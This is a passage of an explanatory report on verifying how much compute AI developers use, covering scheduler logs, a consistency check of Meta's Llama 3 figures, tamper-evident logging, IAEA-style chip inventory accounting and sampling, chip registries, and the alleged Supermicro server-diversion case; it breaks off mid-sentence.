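A training run will probably appear in the scheduler log as several entries rather than one. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, analysed 11 months of records from two Slurm clusters at Meta, with about 16,000 and 8,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The records covered 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours. No job on these clusters could last longer than seven days, so a run of several weeks had to be a series of jobs. If a hardware check stopped a job, the system restarted it under the same number, but other jobs in the series could have different numbers.

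Clusters differ in how they restart failed jobs. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open language models whose engineers had to submit a new job by hand after every error. The 7-billion-parameter model took 49 days of effective training time, and its history is split across the first job and each job submitted after an error.

The outcome codes are also easy to misread. On Meta's larger cluster, about 60 per cent of jobs ended in the state "completed", but those jobs accounted for only 16 per cent of GPU time. The rest went to jobs that crashed, hit their time limit, lost their machines to a higher-priority job, or were cancelled by a user. Large jobs run on more machines and so fail more often. A verifier who kept only the completed jobs would discard 84 per cent of the GPU time, probably including much of the largest training runs.

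Job records also don't show what chips are doing when they have no job. Jobs occupied an average of 83 per cent of the larger cluster and 85 per cent of the smaller one, leaving roughly 31 million unallocated GPU-hours over the 11 months. At 40 per cent utilisation, A100s could perform about $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in those hours, more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Even a busy, well-run cluster therefore has enough spare time to hide a large run. Nothing suggests that anyone at Meta used those hours secretly, and many of the chips were presumably under repair or waiting for a job large enough to fill them.

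### Checking the Llama 3 figures against each other

Meta has published more about one large run than most developers do. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on up to 16,384 H100 chips in a cluster of 24,000. Meta used its own scheduler, MAST, instead of Slurm. The paper gives a training budget of $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The model card, a summary sheet Meta released with the model, puts the training time at 30.84 million GPU-hours, according to the copy on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page.

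Dividing the declared compute by what the chips could have done in the declared hours at the H100's 16-bit peak gives the average utilisation:

$$\frac{3.8 \times 10^{25}}{30.84 \times 10^{6} \times 3{,}600 \times 989 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.35$$

Meta reports higher utilisation, at 43 per cent with 8,192 chips, 41 per cent with 16,384, and 38 per cent in a later stage on very long texts. At about $400 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per second per chip, the rate Meta reports for ordinary pre-training on 16,384 chips, the whole run would have taken 26.4 million GPU-hours, which is 4.4 million fewer than the model card lists.

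Breakdowns explain part of the difference. Chips waiting for a job to restart still add to the GPU-hour total, and Meta reports that the run spent "higher than 90%" of elapsed time on useful training. If the run lost 10 per cent of its time, the expected total rises to 29.3 million GPU-hours. That still leaves 1.5 million GPU-hours unexplained, enough for about two-thirds of the computation in DeepSeek-V3's pre-training.

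The rest may come from the way Meta counted FLOP. *Llama 3.1*, a page of technical notes on the model, gives the training data as 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion parameters times 15.6 trillion tokens is $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, so Meta seems to have calculated its figure with the standard formula rather than measured it. The formula leaves out attention, the computation that relates each token to others in the same text. Nvidia counts $2.17 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP for each sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9 per cent more than the formula gives. On that basis, the run took $4.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and the figures agree if the chips spent 93 per cent of the declared hours on useful training, which fits Meta's statement well.

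This explanation works only if Meta included attention when it measured utilisation. It probably did. Attention takes up a far larger share of the work on long texts, so leaving it out would have lowered the reported utilisation much more when Meta moved to sequences of 131,072 tokens. The reported figure fell only from 41 to 38 per cent.

Other explanations are possible. Meta found that hot afternoons slowed training by 1 to 2 per cent, and that one slow chip can hold up thousands of others. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training jobs running through interruptions, cites a finding that network problems and competing background tasks slow training by 35 per cent on average. A slow job stays in the "running" state, so its record looks normal. The model card also doesn't make clear whether the 30.84 million GPU-hours include post-training.

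The figures are therefore consistent with an honest account but can't confirm it to within a few per cent. Including attention in the compute count changes the expected total by more than 2 million GPU-hours, so someone hiding a run of that size could blame the difference on the counting method. A verifier with the job records could add up the hours directly and see which jobs Meta had included.

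The model card also lists greenhouse gas emissions, but Meta calculated these from the GPU-hours and the chip's maximum power rating of 700 watts, not from a meter reading. They come to about 0.29 kilograms per GPU-hour for all three models on the card. If Meta had overstated the hours, it would have overstated the emissions in the same proportion, so the emissions are not independent evidence of how much power the run used.

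### Breakdowns as evidence

Meta also published a breakdown of the interruptions over 54 days of the run. With all 16,384 chips running throughout, that period would account for at most 21.2 million GPU-hours, or about 69 per cent of the declared total. The job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to install new firmware. Of the 419 unexpected stops, faulty GPUs caused 148, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches or cables 35. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled the other restarts.

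These failures are among the most useful log entries for a verifier. Suppose a GPU fails. The scheduler records that the job stopped and that a new attempt began without the faulty server. To resume, the chips must load the last checkpoint from storage. Each chip saves up to 4 gigabytes of it, so storage may have to deliver as much as 65 terabytes. The building's power demand falls when the job stops and rises when it restarts. Meta reports that demand can change by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of chips stop or start together. A technician then opens a repair ticket and may install a replacement chip with a different serial number and return the old one to the supplier.

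An operator who invented the run would have to fake all of these traces for each of several hundred failures and make the times agree. Some of the records would be outside its control, such as the supplier's list of returned chips. For planned stops, the operator should also be able to produce a maintenance notice dated before the interruption.

Job records and health checks from Meta's research clusters agreed well with hardware replacement records. Kokolis and colleagues used the job records and health checks to calculate 6.5 failures per thousand node-days on the larger cluster and 2.34 on the smaller one, a ratio of 2.8. Technicians replaced GPUs on the larger cluster at about three times the rate of the smaller one.

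A failing job can also leave traces in the records of other people's jobs. One job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times. Because it had high priority, each restart could take machines from lower-priority jobs, and it interrupted 548 of them in total. To delete that job from the log convincingly, someone would also have to explain why Slurm had interrupted the others.

The same failure rates allow a rough check on Llama 3. Its 2,048 servers ran for 54 days, or about 110,600 node-days. That would mean about 260 failures at the smaller cluster's rate and about 720 at the larger cluster's. Meta attributes roughly 330 of its 419 unexpected interruptions, about 78 per cent, to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The chips and the cluster were different, so this shows only that Meta's number is plausible. A log with only ten failures would need a good explanation, but a forger can read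 the study by Kokolis and colleagues and invent a plausible number.

Honest records are also messier than a forger might expect. The software on Meta's research clusters checks the health of every node every five minutes. Kokolis and colleagues attribute a job's failure to a fault if a check detected the fault in the job's last 10 minutes or within 5 minutes after the job ended. Many hardware failures had no identifiable cause. On the larger cluster, 57 per cent of errors on the connection between a GPU and its server came without the expected GPU error code. Over the year, the failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per thousand node-days. Sometimes it rose because a newly added check detected a problem that had probably been there all along. A verifier can't treat every mismatch as a sign of fraud, and should perhaps be more suspicious of a log with none.

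Published summaries contain mistakes too. In Meta's breakdown, the counts add up to 419, but the percentages add up to only about 95. The 148 faulty GPUs are 35.3 per cent of the total, not the printed 30.1 per cent. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network failures, repeats the 30.1 per cent. This looks like a simple error, and recalculating the percentages from the job records would reveal it.

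More recent disclosures are hard to compare with Meta's. The same paper reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, kept training productive for 97 per cent of the time over three months on 9,600 GPUs, and that its monitoring system detected 38,236 explicit failures in that period. If they had all occurred in one job, it would have failed every three and a half minutes and lost only about six seconds each time, so the count presumably covers many jobs or includes faults that did not stop training. A verifier can't use the number without a definition of "failure". The Salamandra report notes that earlier projects only rarely released complete logbooks of their daily problems. The European Open Source AI Index describes even Llama 3.1's training process as not fully documented, despite the detail in Meta's paper.

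### What an operator should log

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that operators keep a registry of everything their chips do, to support the same kind of accounting that Baker and colleagues propose. Slurm's standard record is a good start for such a registry, but it needs several additions:

| What to log | Why Slurm's standard record is not enough |
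|---|---|
| A run number shared by all jobs in the same training run | Slurm numbers jobs, and one run may have many |
| Every attempt, with times in Coordinated Universal Time | The default output omits earlier attempts, and its times have no time zone |
| The serial number of every chip at the start of each attempt | Slurm records server names, and a server can keep its name when its chips change |
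| Hashes of the code, the container and the settings | Slurm records the container's path, not its contents |
| A hash of every checkpoint saved or loaded | Slurm does not record checkpoints |
| The state of every node without a job | Job records cover only allocated nodes |

Hashing a container (a program packaged with the other software it needs) when a job starts records which package the operator declared, but the settings may change later. Meta changed the mix of training data several times during the Llama 3 run, and it could turn on extra monitoring without restarting the job. The log therefore needs an entry with a new hash for every change to the code, data or settings. Even a correct hash does not show that the chips ran the declared program.

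Checkpoint hashes are especially useful because they connect one job to the next. The log entry for each attempt should begin with the hash of the checkpoint it loaded, which should match the last one that an earlier attempt saved. If an operator claims that a run restarted after a failure but the hashes don't match, either a checkpoint is missing from the log or the new job continued a different run. The entry should also include the training step and the number of tokens so far, so that a verifier can later choose two checkpoints and rerun the training between them. For a model of Llama 3's size, the software can hash each chip's part of the checkpoint separately and then hash the list of results, so no machine has to read the whole checkpoint.

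Comparing records depends on accurate clocks. Kokolis and colleagues' method would miss the cause of a failure if the node's clock were half an hour off from the scheduler's. Every server, storage system and power meter should take its time from a common source, and the log should record how far each clock has drifted. Accuracy to within about a second is probably enough for scheduler entries.

The operator also has to keep the records for long enough. Under the EU's transitional rules, a provider may not have to document a model until two years after it went on the market, which is more than two years after training ended. The operator should keep the full log for at least as long as the model is in use, plus a few years. Checkpoints take much more space, so a verifier and an operator might agree to keep all of the hashes but only some of the checkpoints.

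Engineers need most of these entries anyway to know which checkpoint to resume from, which chip failed and which version of the code caused a bug. The longer log could therefore still count as a business record.

### Hash chains and trees

Slurm can write its job records to an ordinary file, which anyone with full administrator rights can edit. A daily hash of the whole file would expose later edits, but the verifier would need the whole file to check a single entry. Operators of large clusters will not want to reveal every job, so a better method has to let the verifier check individual entries without seeing the rest.

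A hash chain is the simplest way to tie the entries together. The software hashes the first entry, joins the result to the second entry and hashes both, and continues in the same way:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th entry, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two strings. Each hash depends on every earlier entry. Suppose an operator gives the verifier $h_{5000}$ on Friday and changes entry 312 on Saturday. Every hash from $h_{312}$ onwards changes, so anyone who recalculates the chain from the edited log will get an $h_{5000}$ that does not match Friday's.

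The disadvantage is that the verifier may have to go through a very long chain to check one entry. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, proposed a tree instead. Take four entries, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The software hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, and finally hashes the two pair hashes together to produce a single root:

$$R = H\big(H(H(a)\,\|\,H(b)) \,\|\, H(H(c)\,\|\,H(d))\big)$$

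The operator signs $R$ and gives it to the verifier as a commitment. To prove later that $c$ is in the log, the operator reveals $c$, the hash of $d$, and the hash of the pair $a$ and $b$. The verifier hashes these together and checks that the result is $R$. The other three entries stay secret, as long as the operator has added a random number to any entry that someone could guess.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a proof of about 3 kilobytes, whereas a hash chain might require 800 megabytes.

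The verifier also needs to know that this month's log continues last month's without changing earlier entries. The operator supplies a small set of hashes from which the verifier can rebuild both the old root and the new one. If both match the commitments, the new log contains every old entry unchanged and in the same order. Crosby and Wallach call this an incremental proof.

They also describe a way to search the log without revealing all of it. The software gives each branch of the tree a summary of the entries below it and includes that summary in the branch's hash. If the summary is the largest number of chips used by any job in the branch, the operator can show the verifier every job that used more than 1,000 chips and prove that it left none out, without opening the branches that contain only smaller jobs. The same technique lets an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and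 prove that it deleted nothing else, which makes it easier to keep a log for years.

A modern cluster could easily handle this load. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype handled 1,750 entries per second on a single processor core. Users of Meta's two research clusters submitted about 11,600 jobs a day, or about one every seven seconds. Recording a health check from each of the clusters' roughly 3,000 servers every five minutes would add about ten entries per second.

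The method works only if someone outside receives and checks the commitments. Otherwise, the operator can rebuild the whole tree after an edit and sign a new root. An operator could also show two verifiers different logs. Crosby and Wallach therefore require that auditors exchange the commitments they receive, or that the operator publish each one where everyone will see the same value. At least one auditor must be honest.

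Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, already works this way. It records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. In *Auditable logs?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Nordberg (2014) notes that it uses the kind of tree that Crosby and Wallach describe. The system shows that such logs are practical, but outsiders would find a training log harder to check. Website owners can search the public logs for certificates they never requested and report any they find. Training logs would be mostly confidential, and nobody outside the company would know which entries ought to be there.

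An outsider's alarm would be valuable because a tree, like any commitment, can't ensure that its entries are true. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious client "could insert garbage", but in their design the clients that supply the entries are separate from the server that stores them. The operator of a training cluster runs both, so it can log a forbidden training run as routine testing, and the tree will preserve that false entry unchanged.

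The operator can also bypass the scheduler. An administrator could mark 200 servers as "under repair", log in to them directly and train a model on their 1,600 chips, using more than a million GPU-hours in a month. The log would show no jobs on those servers, and every hash in it would be correct. The lack of repair tickets and replacement parts might raise suspicion, particularly if the servers used as much electricity as those listed as working.

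## Reconciling a chip inventory: the method of nuclear material accounting

An operator can keep a training run out of the scheduler log by using servers marked "under repair", but the chips still have to be somewhere. A verifier who knows how many chips the operator has, and can find them all, can tell how much hardware needs explaining without relying on the log. Nuclear inspectors have done this kind of bookkeeping for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses it to check that states do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to weapons, and the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines the method's terms.

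### How the IAEA tests an operator's books

The plant operator divides its site into areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. It also takes stock at the start and end of each accounting period. The IAEA calls the discrepancy "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = (PB + X - Y) - PE$$

$PB$ is the opening stock, $X$ is receipts and other increases, $Y$ is shipments and other decreases, and $PE$ is the closing stock. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. Inspectors recalculate it from the plant's records and shipping papers, then check some of the material themselves.

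The acceptable discrepancy depends on the form of the material. Most reactors keep their fuel in separate assemblies that inspectors can count, so MUF should be zero. Any other figure needs an explanation, which is often an accounting mistake. A plant that processes powders or liquids has to weigh and sample them, which introduces measurement error. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.2 per cent of the material at a uranium enrichment plant and 1 per cent at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. It typically treats MUF more than two or three standard errors from zero as significant.

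Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA's "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. Examples are 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Suppose a plant processes 800 kilograms of plutonium between two inventories, and the standard error in the amount unaccounted for is 1 per cent of that, or 8 kilograms. If inspectors raise the alarm only when more than two standard errors, or 16 kilograms, appears to be missing, someone who removes 8 kilograms has about five chances in six of escaping this test.

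The deadline for detection depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still inside used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore plan to check material more often if it is closer to usable. They also choose a detection probability, commonly 20, 50 or 90 per cent for a random sample, and usually keep the probability of a false alarm at around 1 per cent.

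An operator that diverts nuclear material can keep accurate records and hope that the loss looks like measurement error. Or it can falsify the records to show the missing material as still present, in which case inspectors will detect the loss only by measuring the containers the material came from. The IAEA also warns about false write-offs. An operator that records stolen plutonium as waste can bring the material unaccounted for (MUF) to any figure it likes. An operator might also replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant until the inspectors leave.

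### A balance for 100,000 chips

Chips are countable items, like fuel assemblies, so the discrepancy should be zero once the operator has booked all repairs, spares, returns and scrapped units. Here is an invented balance for a large site over the first half of a year:

| Entry | Chips | Operator's record | Record that someone else holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening count, 1 January | 98,304 | Inventory list | Verifier's notes from the last count |
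| + New servers | 4,096 | Purchase orders, installation log | Manufacturer's invoices, customs declarations |
| + Replacement chips | 2,050 | Repair tickets | Manufacturer's warranty shipments |
| − Faulty chips returned | 2,130 | Repair tickets | Manufacturer's return receipts |
| − Moved to another site | 1,024 | Transfer note | None, if the operator runs both sites |
| − Scrapped | 96 | Disposal log | Recycler's certificates |
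| = Book inventory, 30 June | 101,200 | | |
| Closing count, 30 June | 101,072 | | |
| Discrepancy | 128 | | |

The closing count has to include the racks, the spares shelf and the repair bench. Even with all three included, the count is 128 chips below the books, so the verifier looks for records that don't match the hardware. Eight servers, with 64 chips, arrived on 29 June and were missed in the count because they are still in their crates. A courier collected 40 faulty chips on 28 June, but a clerk did not book the return until July. The recycler's certificates list two servers, with 16 chips, that are missing from the disposal log. After these corrections, the books show 101,144 chips and the count is 101,136. The remaining difference of eight chips is one server, which somebody has either misfiled or taken.

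Whether eight missing chips matter depends on the rule. A chip with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second and 40 per cent utilisation performs about $6.3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP in six months. About 1,600 such chips would reach the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP in that time, so 1,600 could serve as the significant quantity for a half-yearly count. The eight chips in the missing server could perform only about 0.5 per cent of the threshold amount.

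The speed of detection matters for chips, as it does for plutonium. If the operator diverted 16,000 chips instead of 1,600, the chips would reach the threshold in 18 days and could be back in their racks long before the next count. Counting every six months is frequent enough only to catch small, slow diversions in time. To catch large ones, the verifier needs unannounced checks between counts.

If 50 recorded chips are missing and 50 unrecorded chips are present, the difference between the records and the count is still zero. The verifier should therefore compare lists of serial numbers as well as totals, and keep a separate balance for each model of chip so that an old chip cannot be counted in place of a new one.

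Some records in the right-hand column are stronger evidence than others. A manufacturer can probably match its shipments by serial number, whereas a customs declaration may give only the number of servers. The transfer of 1,024 chips has no outside record, so the verifier has to look for those chips' serial numbers at the receiving site. It should count the chips at both sites at the same time, or the operator could show it the same chips twice.

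False write-offs are probably the easiest way to cheat. If GPUs and their memory failed as often as in Meta's Llama 3 run, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 4,500 such faults in six months, although not every fault requires a new chip. The invented site recorded 2,226 chips as returned or scrapped. Its operator could falsely declare another 1,600 chips dead, enough for the forbidden run, and the site's total losses would still be below Meta's fault rate. The verifier should accept a write-off only if the manufacturer confirms that it received the chip with that serial number, or if an inspector has seen the dead chip. The IAEA similarly keeps waste stored at a plant under safeguards after it leaves the inventory.

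### How many chips to check

Software can list every serial number in a cluster within minutes, but the operator controls that software. Checking 100,000 chips in person would take far longer, so the verifier checks a random sample from the operator's inventory list.

Suppose that a share $d$ of the listed chips is false, meaning that they are missing or are not the model on the list. One random check hits a genuine chip with probability $1 - d$. The probability that all $n$ checks hit genuine chips is $(1 - d)^n$, so the probability of finding at least one false chip is:

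$$P = 1 - (1 - d)^n$$

Solving for $n$ gives the number of checks needed:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - P)}{\ln(1 - d)}$$

For a site with 100,000 chips:

| False chips | Share | Checks for 50% detection | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 14 | 59 |
| 1,600 | 1.6% | 43 | 186 |
| 500 | 0.5% | 139 | 598 |
| 128 | 0.128% | 542 | 2,339 |

For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false chip, the number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the share of false chips. This number hardly depends on the size of the site. If 5 per cent of the chips are false, 59 checks are enough even at a site with a million chips.

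The simple rule slightly overstates the work when the sample is a large part of the stock, because it allows the verifier to draw the same chip twice. The IAEA uses a formula that corrects for this:

$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of items, $D$ is the number of false ones, and $\beta$ is the accepted probability of missing them all. For 500 false chips among 100,000, the required sample is again 598. To have a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 16 chips are missing, however, the verifier has to check about 17,000, or one in six, and a full count may then be simpler.

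Both formulas assume that a check always detects a false chip. If a check detects one only with probability $q$, the verifier must replace $d$ with $d \times q$. With 5 per cent false chips and checks that detect them half the time, the verifier needs 119 checks instead of 59. If an inspector only reads labels and the operator has built replica servers with convincing labels, $q$ is close to zero and no sample is large enough. Better checks, such as attestation by the chip itself, then help more than a larger number of checks.

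The operator must not be able to predict the sample. It should hand over its inventory list, or a hash of it, before the verifier draws the serial numbers, and it should have no time to move chips afterwards. Chips also tend to go missing by the whole server, so checking all eight chips in one server may reveal no more than checking one. The 59 checks should therefore be in 59 different servers. The verifier should also pick some rack positions at random and check that the serial numbers of the chips there are on the list, because a sample drawn from the list will never include a chip that the operator left off it.

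Small samples are more useful if the verifier makes repeated visits. With 43 checks, the verifier has an even chance of noticing that 1,600 chips are missing. If the chips stay away all year, four independent visits with 43 checks each raise that chance to 94 per cent. An operator that returns the chips between visits would be less likely to be caught, but would lose computing time.

One mismatch doesn't prove cheating. If honest clerks have mistyped one serial number in a thousand, a sample of 598 will contain at least one such error 45 per cent of the time. The IAEA draws a further sample after finding a defect. This makes sense for chips too, because when the mismatch is a typing error, the correct chip will usually be in the right place.

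### Working from the supply side

Inspecting declared sites does not reveal undeclared ones. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to improve its checks on whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. For chips, a verifier can start from the manufacturers' production and sales records, then subtract the chips that have been scrapped and those at declared sites. Any remaining chips are somewhere else.

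The IAEA already compares shipments and receipts in this way, which it calls transit matching. Twice a year it sends states the results and asks about anything that needs following up. Suppose a manufacturer reports selling 5,000 chips to a reseller, but only 4,200 of their serial numbers turn up at declared sites. The verifier then knows which 800 chips to look for and whom to ask first, though it still doesn't know where they are.

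The public figures are much cruder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

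A limit of a million chips excludes very little, because it is more than 600 times the 1,600 that could reach the EU's threshold in six months. Even a 1 per cent error in the production total would amount to about 200,000 chips. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the chips, although it was never meant to include small sites.

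Customs and bank records can also narrow the search for undeclared chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest checking customs data for a sudden rise in a region's chip imports beyond what its declared sites would account for. Banks could also report unusually large purchases of AI hardware. They cite as a precedent Blue Lantern, a US programme in which officials check arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. They concede that an operator could avoid customs by using older or locally made chips, and use shell companies to hide its payments.

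Satellites can help find data centres, but mostly large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit at about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100). The evidence is a single study, in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Larger sites have distinctive cooling equipment, while a site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container. If the operator hides its site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected.

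At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach $10^{25}$ FLOP in about a month. With 1,600, the same run would take six months, in a building that a satellite would probably miss. For hidden sites of this size, supply records are likely to be more useful than photographs, provided that somebody has kept them by serial number.

### Registries and chain of custody

A chip registry would hold those records. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes giving every advanced AI chip a unique identifier and logging every change of owner from manufacture to destruction. He thinks the registry could begin with reports from six companies, all of which he considers fully capable of tracking and reporting transfers: Nvidia, TSMC (the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The list may have been adequate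 as a first step, but it leaves out AMD and Huawei, which also sell AI chips, and the many smaller buyers.

In Belfield's next stage, a chain of custody would make someone responsible for each chip at all times. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would be responsible, which would give resellers a reason to care who their customers are. Inspectors would audit the registry at random, from chip factories to data centres. Belfield thinks this would probably be enough, because anyone planning a very large training run would have to divert many chips. The sampling formula supports this argument for large diversions but not for small ones.

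Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six include tracking of chip production, but only three include inspections of chip factories. Without factory inspections, a registry relies on the manufacturer's own report of how many chips it made, and checking an inventory against the registry won't reveal that an unregistered chip is missing.

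The proposals present chip accounting as fairly feasible, but only under major conditions. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in, while most of the other mechanisms they examine need years of research first. They would rather track chips than search for data centres, partly because several small sites can now work together on one training run. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips to work with today's supply chain, in which three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. They did not consider legal or commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's tracking.

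The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. It would also ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and monitor those above $10^{22}$. Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would take about five years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, but only 18 days to reach $10^{22}$. The proposal depends on states finding existing chips through mandatory reports, purchase records, intelligence and whistleblowers. Its supporters believe it would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

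Existing chips are the weak point of every registry, because a balance needs an opening stock and manufacturers have already sold about 20 million chips. Registering all new chips from a certain date would at least stop the hidden stock from growing. Belfield adds that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, since each generation is soon out of date. That is reassuring if only the largest training runs are dangerous. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to keep reducing the computation needed for a dangerous model, and if they do, an old hidden cluster could become more dangerous over time.

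### Chips compared with uranium

Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in some ways. They have serial numbers and don't get stuck in pipes as nuclear material can, so the verifier doesn't have to allow for measurement error. They are also harder to hide than 8 kilograms of plutonium, because an operator needs hundreds or thousands of them, plus electricity and cooling. Their supply chain is narrower too. According to Belfield, many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each type of equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59.

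But nuclear material is much easier to recognise than chips. It gives off measurable radiation and leaves particles behind. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and can find traces of past work in particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. If someone removes 2,000 chips from a room, empty racks and thick power cables may remain, but no comparable trace of which chips were there or what they computed.

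The significant quantity is also less stable for chips than for plutonium, because it depends on the rule, the time available and the state of the algorithms. Eight kilograms of plutonium poses the same threat anywhere, and better software won't reduce the amount needed. The chip figure also has to apply to all of an operator's sites combined, since gaps that don't look serious alone can add up. Thirteen sites missing 128 chips each would together be missing more than 1,600.

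A forbidden training run, unlike a bomb, does not require diversion. Someone who wants to turn a power station's fuel into a weapon has to take it out of the reactor and process it, which changes the inventory. An operator can train a forbidden model for a month on 20,000 declared chips without removing any from their racks, and the next count can still show no discrepancy.

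## Is the counted chip real? The Supermicro prosecution and NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

Counting chips works only if the inspector can tell a real chip from an imitation. US prosecutors allege that a smuggling group used thousands of servers that did not work to deceive inspectors.

### The allegations

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against three men connected with Supermicro, a California company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The company is not a defendant, as it said the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

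The main official account is a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia, which they call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The servers typically went through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them on to China without the licence that US law requires. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly took this route between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

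The release gives no chip count, but a recent sale allows a rough estimate. According to DNA India's *Nvidia Chip Scandal*, a Chinese company paid nearly $15 million for 28 servers with Blackwell chips, or about $535,000 per server. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 4,700 servers, which would hold about 37,000 chips if each server had eight. If each chip had a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second and ran at 40 per cent utilisation, together they could reach the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP in about eight days.

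Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as Company-1's orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

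Prosecutors say the group filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas of servers for an audit in August 2025, when the real servers had already gone to China. One of the auditors was allegedly elsewhere, at entertainment paid for by Company-1, while Sun sent him photos and videos of the replicas (Scannell, 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*). Some of the replicas were allegedly used again that December, when the US Department of Commerce came to check what had happened to the exported servers. Security cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, including by changing their labels and serial numbers. Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

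Sun first pleaded not guilty but changed his plea in October 2026, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). He admitted four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was not among the three charges announced in March. He must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), and a judge will sentence him on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond, Tom's Hardware reports. Rubenfeld's *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (2026) gave his new trial date as March 2027, but the later EconoTimes article says he is due in court on 3 May. Chang remains at large. Sun's plea supports the prosecutors' account, but no court has yet tested the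 evidence against the other two.

### Why 2,107 servers proved so little

EconoTimes reports that Supermicro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers in the company's own audit in August 2025, four months before the Commerce Department's check. The U.S. Attorney's Office refers only to "thousands" of replicas and gives no exact count for either inspection, so the figure is plausible but depends on one news site's reading of the court records. With eight chips each, 2,107 servers would hold 16,856 chips, more than ten times the 1,600 that could reach the EU's threshold in six months.

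If the allegations are true, the auditors had a set of records that agreed with one another:

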